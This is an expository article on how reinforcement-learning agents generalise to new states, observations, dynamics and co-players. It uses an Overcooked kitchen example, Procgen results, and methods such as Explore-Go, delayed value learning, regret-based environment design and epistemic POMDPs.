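# Generalisation in reinforcement learning to new states, observations, dynamics and other agents

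## What it means for a trained agent to face a changed environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and earns a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp (2026) lists successes including Atari games, StarCraft II, racing, the magnetic control of fusion plasmas and the navigation of stratospheric balloons. He adds that the prominent successes came largely in fields with very accurate simulators, and that the resulting agents typically do not transfer to settings that differ even slightly from the one they trained in.

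Generalisation is an agent's ability to keep performing well in conditions that its training did not include. For a long time, researchers hardly measured it, because their standard tests scored agents in the same environment they had trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this practice with supervised learning, where researchers test on examples held out of training. When researchers did change the environment, even just the random seed that sets up the start of a game, agents often failed.

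Four things can change between training and use. The agent may encounter situations it has never seen, familiar situations may look different, its actions may have different effects, and other agents may behave in unfamiliar ways. We can define all four with a single cooking game.

### One kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study how AI agents work alongside people. Two cooks share a small grid of floor tiles, counters, pots and dispensers. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both cooks 20 points. At each step, a cook takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the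 cook. In the paper's simulations, an episode (one complete game) lasted 400 steps.

Leave the second cook out for the moment. The *state* $s$ is everything about the present moment that bears on what happens next: the map of the kitchen, where the cook stands and faces, what the cook is holding, how far the soup has got. The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The *reward function* $R$ assigns the points, and the *initial-state distribution* $p(s_0)$ fixes how a game begins. Together with the set of states $S$ and the set of actions $A$, these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP:

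$$M = (S, A, R, T, p).$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no further help from the past.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. Its *return* is the total reward it collects over an episode,

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

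where $H$ is the last time step and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own choices. A cook who serves five soups has a return of 100. Where a task has no natural end, researchers instead shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that the sum stays finite. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

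The agent often receives only an *observation* of the state, such as a picture of the kitchen, produced by an observation function $\phi$. A picture may leave things out, such as the number of onions in a closed pot. The process is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and a policy can do better by using the whole history of the episode so far than by reacting only to the latest picture.

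### A family of kitchens

An MDP describes one kitchen, and a policy that has mastered one kitchen may have memorised it. To ask about generalisation, one needs a collection of related kitchens and a way of picking some for training and others for testing. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor proposed the contextual MDP for this purpose in 2015. Kirk and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c)).$$

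The new element is the *context* $c$, a member of the context set $C$. It is the seed or list of parameters that fixes one version of the environment. The full state is the pair $(s', c)$, where $s'$ is the underlying situation, a member of the set $S'$. $O$ is the set of possible observations. Each episode starts with a draw of $c$ from the distribution $p(c)$, followed by a draw of the starting situation from $p(s' \mid c)$. The transition function $T$ must give zero probability to any transition that alters $c$, so the context stays the same throughout an episode.

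Because the reward, transition, observation and initial-state functions all take $c$ as an input, the context determines everything about the resulting MDP except the set of actions. Researchers still use this definition. For example, *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator for training agents to probe computer networks for weaknesses, draws a context once per episode, which determines the dynamics, rewards, observations and initial state.

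Biedenkapp objects that the assumption of a constant context fits the real world badly. A delivery robot that steps off the pavement to let someone pass encounters different friction on the grass in the middle of its task, and its own choices drain its battery. An MDP can still model such changes, including an oil spill halfway through a kitchen game, if its state includes friction or battery charge. But they then no longer count as changes of context, so the split between training and test contexts does not apply to them.

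The definition also leaves open whether the agent receives $c$ as part of its input, which can limit the reward any policy can achieve. Biedenkapp gives a minimal example with two contexts and two actions, each labelled 0 and 1. The reward is 1 when the action differs from the context and 0 when they match. If the two contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot tell them apart, every policy averages one half on its first move, and training cannot improve on that. A policy that receives the context can earn 1 every time. If the context is hidden but the episode lasts several moves and the reward is part of the agent's input, the agent can infer the context from its first move and choose correctly from then on.

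In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) recommend designing tests so that one policy is optimal in every training and test setting. This requires that the policy be given, or be able to infer, the information it needs to choose the best action. Supervised learning meets this condition because the same photograph is never labelled "dog" in one data set and "cat" in another. In reinforcement learning, the condition can fail. There is always a policy that maximises average return across all the contexts, but it may not be optimal in any of them. In that case, a low test score is weak evidence of how well the agent learned.

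### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap between them

An experimenter chooses two subsets of the context set, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. Restricting the contextual MDP to a subset means keeping only those contexts and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The agent may interact with $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}$ for a fixed number of steps or episodes, and the aim is to produce the policy with the highest expected return on the other subset:

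$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{M}_c$ is the MDP that context $c$ picks out. Kirk and colleagues name this problem *zero-shot policy transfer*. Their running example is Procgen, a suite of arcade games whose levels a program generates from numbered seeds. The standard procedure there trains an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game and then scores it on the full range of levels.

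A natural measure of what the agent loses on the way is the *generalisation gap*, average return on the training contexts minus average return on the test contexts:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

Suppose one cook averages 200 points in its training kitchens and 120 in new ones, a gap of 80. Another presses buttons at random, never completes a soup, and scores 0 in both, so its gap is 0. By this measure the second cook generalises perfectly, because it performs equally badly everywhere. A small gap can also hide a real failure to carry skills over if the test kitchens are easier than the training ones, and the gap means very little if the two sets of kitchens award different points per soup.

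Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting test return first, with the gap as a supplement. They suggest that if method A beats method B on the test contexts but has a much larger gap, one might still prefer B for some new setting, because its performance there should be closer to its training performance. That argument holds only when the agent will be used in contexts that differ from the test contexts. When the two are similar, a cook who scores 120 on the test is better than one who scores 100, regardless of their training scores.

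### How far away the test is, and whether learning continues

Test contexts can come from the same distribution as the training contexts or from outside it. If an agent trains on 200 randomly generated kitchens and is tested on others from the same generator, the test measures only whether 200 were enough to learn the general pattern. Irpan and Song confine their definition of the gap to this case. Kitchens twice as wide as any the generator can produce are outside the training distribution, as is a real building for a robot trained in a simulator. More contexts from the training distribution would not necessarily help in either case.

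When more than one feature of the environment varies, an intermediate case is a new combination of familiar features. For example, an agent might train in small kitchens with slippery floors and large kitchens with dry floors, then face a large kitchen with a slippery floor. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, and reserve "extrapolation" for tests that lie outside the training contexts and any combination of them.

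No method can succeed on every such test, because one can always invent a context in which everything the agent learned is wrong. Success therefore depends on structure that training and test share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022) notes that without assumptions about what stays the same, training and test tasks could differ arbitrarily. The shared structure can be quite strong. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies an agent that trains in a single context and must cope with others. The physical systems it considers obey the same differential equations in every context, and only quantities such as friction, stiffness or mass change.

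"Zero-shot" here means that the agent gets no further training in the test setting. Its behaviour can still adapt within an episode, because the policy may use everything it has observed since the episode began. A cook that slides past the pot once, for example, can aim shorter the next time without any change to its network weights. The definition excludes carrying lessons from one test episode to the next and updating the weights on test data.

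An agent that fails when it first enters a changed environment may still have learned something that applies there. Schäfer (2022), in *Task Generalisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated warehouse robots in small warehouses for 50 million time steps and then put them in a larger one. None delivered more than a few shelves, and the robots got stuck. After about 20 million steps of further training in the large warehouse, however, the same agents reached significantly higher returns than agents that had trained there from scratch. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, separate three situations: an agent may be able to directly reuse what it has learned, it may need a limited amount of additional learning, or it may have to acquire something new.

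Kirk and colleagues defend the zero-shot test on practical grounds. At the time of their survey, training a reinforcement learning agent from scratch in the real world was often too slow and unsafe, so an agent had to perform reasonably well when first deployed, even if it would keep learning afterwards. A policy that keeps changing would also need a new safety audit after each update.

### The second cook

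An MDP has only one decision-maker, so any other agent must be treated as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, as Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Littman instead used the Markov game, in which every player has its own set of actions, the next state depends on what all of them do, and each player tries to maximise its own rewards.

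In the kitchen both cooks receive the same reward. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, describe it as a two-player cooperative Markov game, $\langle S, A, T, R, \rho_0, H \rangle$. The symbols mean what they did before, with $\rho_0$ for the initial-state distribution, except that $T$ and $R$ now take two actions, one from each cook. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ and its partner follows $\pi_p$, the expected return is

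$$\mathcal{R}(\pi, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, a^p_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi,\quad a^p_t \sim \pi_p.$$

When the environment includes another agent, the return depends on both agents' policies, and the trained agent controls only its own. For example, the score of an agent that cooks with a partner is defined only for a given partner.

The same holds when the opponent changes, as in Littman's experiments with a two-player game of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Littman used a standard method to train one player against an opponent that moved at random, then tested it against three opponents with the same pitch, ball and rules. It won 99.4% of its completed games against the random player, 26.1% against a simple hand-written strategy, and none against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

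Kirk and colleagues exclude multi-agent work from their survey. They grant that co-players could be modelled as part of the transition function, but the methods for multi-agent problems tend to be quite different and make explicit use of the fact that the variation comes from other agents. Carroll and colleagues had already modelled a co-player this way. They trained a network to imitate recorded human players, placed it in the kitchen as the second cook, treated its choices as part of the dynamics, and trained their agent with an ordinary single-agent algorithm. The distinction between an unfamiliar partner and an unfamiliar environment is therefore partly a modelling choice, and the other kinds of change can likewise be rewritten as one another. Separating them is still useful because each one invalidates a different part of what the agent has learned.

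### Where the four changes enter

The most general version of the game has several players and partial observation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) defines it with separate distributions for the initial state, the transitions and the observations, and a policy for each player. A change in states, observations, dynamics or other agents alters one of these.

| Kind of change | What differs from training | In the kitchen |
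|---|---|---|
| State shift | Initial-state distribution, $p(s_0 \mid c)$ | A new layout |
| Observation shift | Observation function, $\phi$ | Recoloured tiles |
| Dynamics shift | Transition function, $T$ | Slippery floors |
| Co-player shift | The other player's policy, $\pi_p$ | An unfamiliar cook |

A *state shift* puts the agent in situations, such as new levels or layouts, that training did not contain. A new layout counts as a new initial state because the map is part of the state. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) treats its kitchens this way. The layout determines the initial state, and all layouts share one transition function and one reward function. A counter in a new place blocks a step that used to succeed, but walking into a counter has the same result in every kitchen. Schäfer notes that unfamiliar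 states still bring unfamiliar transitions, rewards and observations, because all three are functions of the state.

In an *observation shift*, the underlying situation is familiar but the agent's input shows it differently. Painting the floor green and the onions blue, or moving the camera, leaves the right action in each state unchanged and breaks only the agent's learned mapping from images to actions.

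A *dynamics shift* means that the same action in the same state has different results than in training. On a slippery floor, "left" sometimes moves the cook two tiles. The change may not be visible, which makes it hard to handle for an agent that reacts only to its current observation. Irpan and Song describe a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. The robot can get the same reading under strong and weak gravity but need to move differently, so a policy with no memory and no gravity reading cannot be optimal under both.

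In a *co-player shift*, the partners or opponents at test time behave differently from those the agent met in training, but not necessarily worse. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents separately, each with copies of itself, and compared what they did in a kitchen called Counter Circuit when the cook was holding an onion, standing just below a pot and facing left. Some agents tended to move left, and others to turn to the pot. Either habit can work with a partner who expects it. The number of other agents can also change, as Ahmed and colleagues observe.

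The reward function and the set of actions can also change, for instance when the customers want a different soup or the robot has lost its gripper, although Kirk and colleagues keep the set of actions fixed. If the goal changes, the agent must either receive the new goal as part of its input or be able to infer it from the rewards and events of the episode. Otherwise, two kitchens that look the same would require different actions, and the agent could not tell which one it was in.

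These labels describe the environment, but do not determine how hard a change will be for a particular agent. Mesbah and Wu trained two systems to predict the effects of actions in one room of a four-room grid, then tested the predictions in the other rooms without further training. The rules of movement were the same everywhere. When the input was the agent's position on the overall map, prediction errors grew in the new rooms, especially for positions far outside the training range. When the input was the distance to nearby obstacles, the errors stayed much more stable. They call the distance input an optimistic reference because they designed it to be insensitive to this kind of move. The rooms also differed in layout as well as location. Even so, the same state shift was severe or mild depending on the agent's input.

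When two or more of the changes occur in the same test, the result is a *combined shift*. Zhang and colleagues study one such pair, new kitchens together with new partners, under the name "socio-situational shift". The objective for a test of this sort joins the two formalisms:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}(c),\ \pi_p \sim P_{\text{test}}}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \pi_p; c)\right],$$

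where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of partners the agent will meet and $c$ fixes the kitchen. Slippery floors and recoloured tiles fit into the same expression, since the context can set $T$ and $\phi$ as readily as it sets the layout. An experimenter can therefore vary the kitchen while keeping the partner, vary the partner while keeping the kitchen, or vary both, and an agent that copes with each change by itself may still fail when they arrive together.

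## New states: levels and layouts the agent has not seen

State shift is the easiest of the four kinds of change to produce, because a program can generate as many new levels as an experimenter wants. Agents often master their training levels but do badly on new ones from the same generator, even though the rules stay the same.

### Why mastering the training levels is not enough

A very small change can cause the failure. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player scores by walking along each line segment of a grid for the first time while avoiding enemies. When they started the game with one segment already filled in, the agent's reward fell by about a factor of ten, even though it was at least as close to finishing the level as in a normal start.

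Training only requires the agent to act well in the states it encounters, and as the policy improves, these narrow to the states along its preferred route. The policy can rely on any input feature that happens to accompany the right action on that route. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. An agent starts at one of the four tips of a cross and must reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting tip and background colour, so each colour goes with exactly one action along the best routes. A policy can therefore perform perfectly in training by using only the colour and ignoring the agent's position. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps, learned all four contexts perfectly but failed to generalise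 to a new background colour.

### Procgen and the number of levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to measure failure to generalise to unseen levels. In each of its 16 games, the seed sets the layout and where and when objects appear. It also sets colours and textures, so the test includes some observation shift. In every game the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions.

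The standard procedure for the easy setting is to train on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Test levels come from the generator's nearly endless supply, so almost all of them are new to the agent. The hard setting uses 500 training levels and 200 million steps. Training on each game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor in the hard setting, compared with 3 hours in the easy one. Researchers still use the easy protocol, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

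Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels to find out how many levels an agent needs to generalise. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted the small sets, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Beyond a certain set size, adding levels also raised the training score in many games. In supervised learning, the training score commonly falls as the data set grows because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others in the same set.

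The hard test uses 500 training levels because agents begin to generalise at around that number. Training data are therefore scarce, and a poor score does not mean that the same algorithm would fail with 10,000 levels. Where a generator exists, training on more levels is the most direct remedy for state shift. Larger networks also improved test scores.

In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order, moving on only when they completed one, much as in older Atari benchmarks. They became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

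A generalisation gap is easier to interpret next to the score of an agent that acts at random. Keshari (2026) measured random play on eight of the games in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* In *Heist*, the agent must collect keys to open locks on the way to a gem, and it scores 10 points for completing a level and 0 otherwise. After 25 million steps, PPO agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, which means they completed about 69% of them, while random play averaged 3.54. On new levels, the agents averaged 3.00, no better than random play at 3.15. Keshari's training setup differed from the usual one in some details, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the original *Heist* test curve also ends near 2.

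### Reachable and unreachable states

An agent could have reached some new states during training. Suppose an agent playing a cook always starts by the door in training, and the test starts it beside the sink in the same kitchen, where it could have walked during training. If the test instead uses a kitchen with a different layout, the agent could not have reached that layout in training, because none of its actions can move the counters.

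Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, define a state as *reachable* if some sequence of actions, begun from a training start, leads to it with probability above zero:

$$S_r = \{\, s : \exists\, \pi \text{ with } \Pr(\text{visit } s \mid \pi,\ s_0 \in S_0^{\text{train}}) > 0 \,\}.$$

An agent that starts in a reachable state stays within the reachable states, so a policy that is optimal in all of them is optimal in any test that starts from one. Such a test requires only coverage, and a lookup table with the right action for every reachable state would pass it. The table has no entry for an unreachable state. Success there depends on how the agent's network responds to an input unlike any it received in training.

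Ordinary training does not aim to cover even the reachable states, because once an agent has found a good route, exploring elsewhere does not improve its training score. Weltevrede and colleagues tested the consequences in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with 40 training starts. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the return that follows each action. It trained on a replay buffer that stored all of its past experience, and they varied how long it kept taking random actions.

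Longer exploration hardly changed the training score, but it made the policy optimal in a larger share of the reachable states and raised scores on 40 new reachable starts. It also raised scores in unreachable rooms, whose doorways had moved. Better coverage of the reachable states explains the higher scores on the new starts, but it does not explain the improvement in the rooms with moved doorways.

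### Exploring more widely

The coloured cross suggests why exploration helps even with unreachable states. An agent that leaves the best route sees each background colour at all four tips, where different actions are correct. Once those states are in the training data, colour no longer predicts the correct action, and the policy has to use position. Exploration works like data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples that keep the same correct answer, such as a mirrored photograph of a dog.

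However, exploring more states can also make a DQN's value estimates less accurate. A DQN learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of the next state's value. In states it visits only while exploring, that estimate is often wrong, so the agent trains on false targets. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random transitions to the replay buffer in the four-room grid, test scores rose slightly, but so did the average error of the agent's value estimates.

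Their method, Explore-Go, changes how each training episode begins:

1. Draw a number of steps $k$ at random between 0 and a fixed maximum $K$.
2. For $k$ steps, follow a separate policy that ignores reward and only seeks out new states.
3. Treat the state it ends in as the start of the episode, and hand control to the main agent.
4. Train the main agent only on what happens from then on.

The main agent thus practises from many more starting points, and its value estimates there become accurate because it follows its own policy to the end of each episode. In the four-room grid, with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, Explore-Go improved the test scores of both DQN and PPO. A method that explores throughout training visited a larger fraction of the grid but had larger value errors and generalised less well. Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze where the agent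 sees only what is in front of it.

Results on Procgen were much weaker. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported no significant difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games, apparent gains in three and possible losses in two. All three games with gains contain objects that move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent barely explores. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring policy did not find enough new states in the other games. If so, the method depends on a good exploring policy, which is hard to train when every level is different.

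### Separating and delaying value learning

PPO also trains a value function, $V(s)$, which predicts the return from state $s$ onwards. An action becomes more likely when its outcome is better than predicted. Values can be harder to generalise than actions. Two kitchens may look identical around the pot and require the same move there, but their values differ if the serving area is further away in one. To predict both values correctly, the network must use some detail that distinguishes the kitchens, which encourages memorisation.

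Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect through a quantity called stiffness. If $g(s)$ is the gradient of the value error at state $s$, meaning the direction in which training would adjust the network's weights to correct it, then

$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(s')\rVert}.$$

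High stiffness means that correcting the prediction at one state also helps at the other, while low stiffness suggests that the network is learning states one by one. Average stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200. With a fixed number of steps, each extra level leaves fewer samples for the others. More levels therefore help the policy generalise but make the value function harder to learn.

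Earlier methods used separate networks for the policy and the values. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) periodically trains the policy network to predict values as well, so that it learns useful features. Decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC) instead trains the policy network to predict the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. This choice is based on the assumption that the advantage depends less on the details of a particular level than the value does.

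Moon and colleagues kept a single network and delayed the value updates, in a method called delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG). In the first phase, the policy learns from fresh experience while a penalty discourages changes to the value predictions. After several rounds, the value function trains on all the experience collected since its last update while a penalty discourages changes to the policy. Another version, DDCPG, adds the task of classifying whether a state, an action and a next state belong together. The table gives average test returns after the standard easy training. The overall score is the average, across all 16 games, of each method's return divided by PPO's.

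| Method | Overall, PPO = 100 | *BigFish* | *CoinRun* | *Heist* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| DAAC | 136.7 | 15.3 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| PPG | 160.3 | 16.4 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| DCPG | 184.5 | 23.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| DDCPG | 202.2 | 25.9 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

Much of the apparent doubling comes from two games, *BigFish* and *Dodgeball*, where PPO scores very low. DDCPG's average over the other 14 games is about 143. In *Heist*, only DDCPG is clearly above 3.15, the score Keshari measured for random play, though on a different sample of levels.

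DCPG delays value updates and Explore-Go works by making values more accurate, but both are meant to stop the agent from fitting values closely to a small, unrepresentative set of states. The two approaches don't conflict, because DCPG's predictions stay below the true values only early in training and catch up later.

### Fewer distinctions, larger tasks

In all the tests described so far, the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study when a policy can generalise to a much larger version of its task. Their main example is the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent never observes its position, only whether its last step took it closer to the goal. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and up to 50 steps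 away in testing.

If the agent treated every position as a separate state, nearly every state in the test would be new. But to choose a good move it only needs to know roughly which way the goal lies, and its last few moves and signals are enough for that. An *abstraction* $\phi$ is a function that assigns each history of observations and actions to one of a small number of abstract states, and the policy chooses its action from the abstract state alone. Mustakim and Lehnert prove a limit on how much return such a policy can lose in the test compared with the best possible policy. In simplified notation,

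$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\left[E_{\text{merge}}(d) + E_{\text{shift}}(d)\right].$$

$E_{\text{merge}}$ is the error from treating different histories as the same. $E_{\text{shift}}$ measures how far the rewards and transitions between abstract states differ between training and test. The sum has two terms, one weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each state in the test and the other by how often the abstract policy does. Errors in states that neither policy visits therefore do not add to it.

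Adding abstract states reduces the first error but can increase the second, because more of the states needed in the test will be missing from training. In the hot-and-cold game, Mustakim and Lehnert let the policy remember only its last few steps and counted its mistakes from 50 steps away. One or two steps of memory were too few to identify the direction, and four worked much better. Mistakes increased again with longer memories, because the agent kept encountering histories it had not seen in training and had to act at random.

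In a second task, a sign at the start shows left or right, and the agent then walks along a featureless corridor. Three abstract states (go left, go right, arrived) were enough for a corridor of any length. A policy that used the full history was soon choosing at random as corridors got longer.

Mustakim and Lehnert chose these abstractions by hand and worked out the hot-and-cold policies by listing every possible history. How an agent could discover a good abstraction from experience remains an open question. Their argument for fewer abstract states is compatible with the finding that larger networks do better on Procgen, because a network with many parameters can still treat many different inputs alike.

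### Letting a teacher choose the levels

The remedies above mostly take the training levels as given, but with a generator one can also choose which levels to train on. The simplest choice is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random, but many random levels may teach the agent little. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so it rarely needs to learn what the key is for.

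*Unsupervised environment design* automates the choice. A teacher sets the level's parameters $\theta$, which play the role of the context, and a student with policy $\pi$ trains on the result. (Some versions choose opponents as well as levels.) A teacher that earned reward for making the student fail would build impossible levels, so the usual objective is regret instead:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta),$$

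where $U$ is expected discounted return and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. When success and failure are the only outcomes, regret is zero on an impossible level, where the best policy fails too, and zero on a level the student has mastered. It is high on levels that are solvable but that the student cannot yet solve. The teacher tries to maximise regret and the student to minimise it:

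$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\ \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

The best policy for each level is normally unknown, so regret has to be estimated. PAIRED (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second student, the antagonist. Both students play the level, and the teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the first student's. The antagonist can earn a high return only if the level is solvable, so the teacher gains nothing from impossible levels. According to Mead and colleagues, teachers trained in this way tend to produce levels that vary too little, and methods that select from random levels usually beat them.

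Prioritized Level Replay, from Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), is the best known of those methods. It has no trained teacher, only a buffer of levels with scores, and it repeats a short loop:

1. Either generate a new random level or pick a stored one, favouring those with high scores.
2. Let the student play the level and record what happened.
3. Compute a new score that estimates the student's regret on that level.
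4. Keep the level in the buffer if its score is high enough, and return to the first step.

One common score takes the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts the value it currently predicts, averaged over the $T$ steps of the episode:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(R_{\max} - \hat V(s_t)\right).$$

The score is high if the student once earned a high return on the level but now predicts a low one. If the student has never solved the level, $R_{\max}$ stays low and so does the score, even though this may be the level it most needs to practise. Under the Procgen protocol, the method can only reorder the 200 training levels. In the comparison by Moon and colleagues, it reached 130% of PPO's overall score.

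### What minimax regret guarantees

The regret objective is appealing because it can guarantee performance on levels the student has never seen. Suppose that solving a level always gives a return between 0.9 and 1, that failing gives 0, and that one policy can solve every solvable level. That policy's regret is at most 0.1 on any level, while a policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.9 there. A policy that minimises its worst-case regret must therefore solve every solvable level.

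The student is guaranteed to have such a policy only if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither the teacher can raise the student's regret nor the student lower it by changing strategy alone. Training with neural networks may never reach that equilibrium, and until it does, the student may fail on any number of levels. The guarantee also applies to true regret, which practical methods only estimate, and covers only levels the teacher can build.

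Mead and colleagues show that the choice of estimate matters a lot. In 13-by-13 mazes where the student needed the key, Prioritized Level Replay performed extremely poorly with either of its usual scores. Their replacement score is high when the student reaches a promising position but then gets less reward than expected from there, and it is zero for levels the student has never solved. With this score, Prioritized Level Replay was the best of the existing methods they tested.

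They also trained a teacher that builds the maze piece by piece as the student explores it, so the teacher receives feedback on each piece instead of one score for the whole level. In mazes of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, this teacher did much better than the replay methods, which depend on random generation to produce useful levels. Training took about four times as long. All of these are small grid worlds, where it is easy to tell which part of the level the student can see.

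If no level generator is available, a learned model may replace it. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent would observe next, on a million recorded steps per game from 200 Procgen levels. It combines this model with an automatic curriculum and tests the resulting agents on unseen levels.

### Uncertainty about which level this is

The guarantee assumed that one policy can solve every solvable level. An agent that has seen only 200 levels may not have enough information to learn that policy, even if the whole level is visible on the screen. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a hidden form of partial observability. Many policies fit the training levels equally well, and the training levels do not determine which of them will work in the level the agent now faces.

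Let $D$ be the set of training levels and $p(M \mid D)$ the probability, given those levels, that the new one is the decision process $M$. The best policy under this uncertainty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid D)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, M)\right].$$

This is the same as solving a POMDP in which each episode draws a process $M$ and the agent must act without being told which. Ghosh and colleagues call it the *epistemic POMDP* because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge of $M$, not from limits on what it can observe. Ordinary training maximises the average return over the training levels, each of which the agent can learn exactly with enough practice.

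They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture and names what it shows, and after a wrong answer it loses a point and guesses again. It soon learns the answer for every training picture, so it never needs a second guess on those. For a new picture, the evidence might leave four possible labels, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A policy that always gives the most likely label has a 60% chance of being wrong, in which case it repeats the same mistake forever. A policy that remembers its wrong guesses and works down the list needs two guesses on average and never more than four. Without memory, the best policy guesses at random. If label $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the agent picks it with probability $q_i$, the average number of guesses is $\sum_i p_i/q_i$. The minimum is about 3.8, reached when each $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$.

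Any single fully observed MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses no memory. But an agent may need both memory and randomness in a new level that it only partly understands, and training to perfection on known levels gives it no incentive to learn to use either.

Results from Procgen fit this account but do not prove it. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and researchers can either sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In *Miner*, Keshari found that the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play averaged 1.17. One plausible cause is that always taking the most probable action repeats a failing sequence that a random action would have broken, but Keshari did not isolate this cause. In *FruitBot*, taking the most probable action scored higher,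 averaging 25.79 against 22.89 with sampling.

Ghosh and colleagues proposed training several policies on different subsets of the levels and combining them, using disagreement among the policies as a measure of uncertainty. Zisselman and colleagues (2023) had the agent explore during the test until it reached a state where it could act with confidence. According to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), earlier methods had improved only slightly on a random walk in *Maze* and *Heist*, Procgen's two hardest games for generalisation. *Blindfolded Experts* trains agents to imitate demonstrators who lack some information about the task and have to search for the solution. These agents did better on unseen levels than agents that imitated fully informed demonstrators, whose direct routes contain no examples of what to do when the way is unknown.

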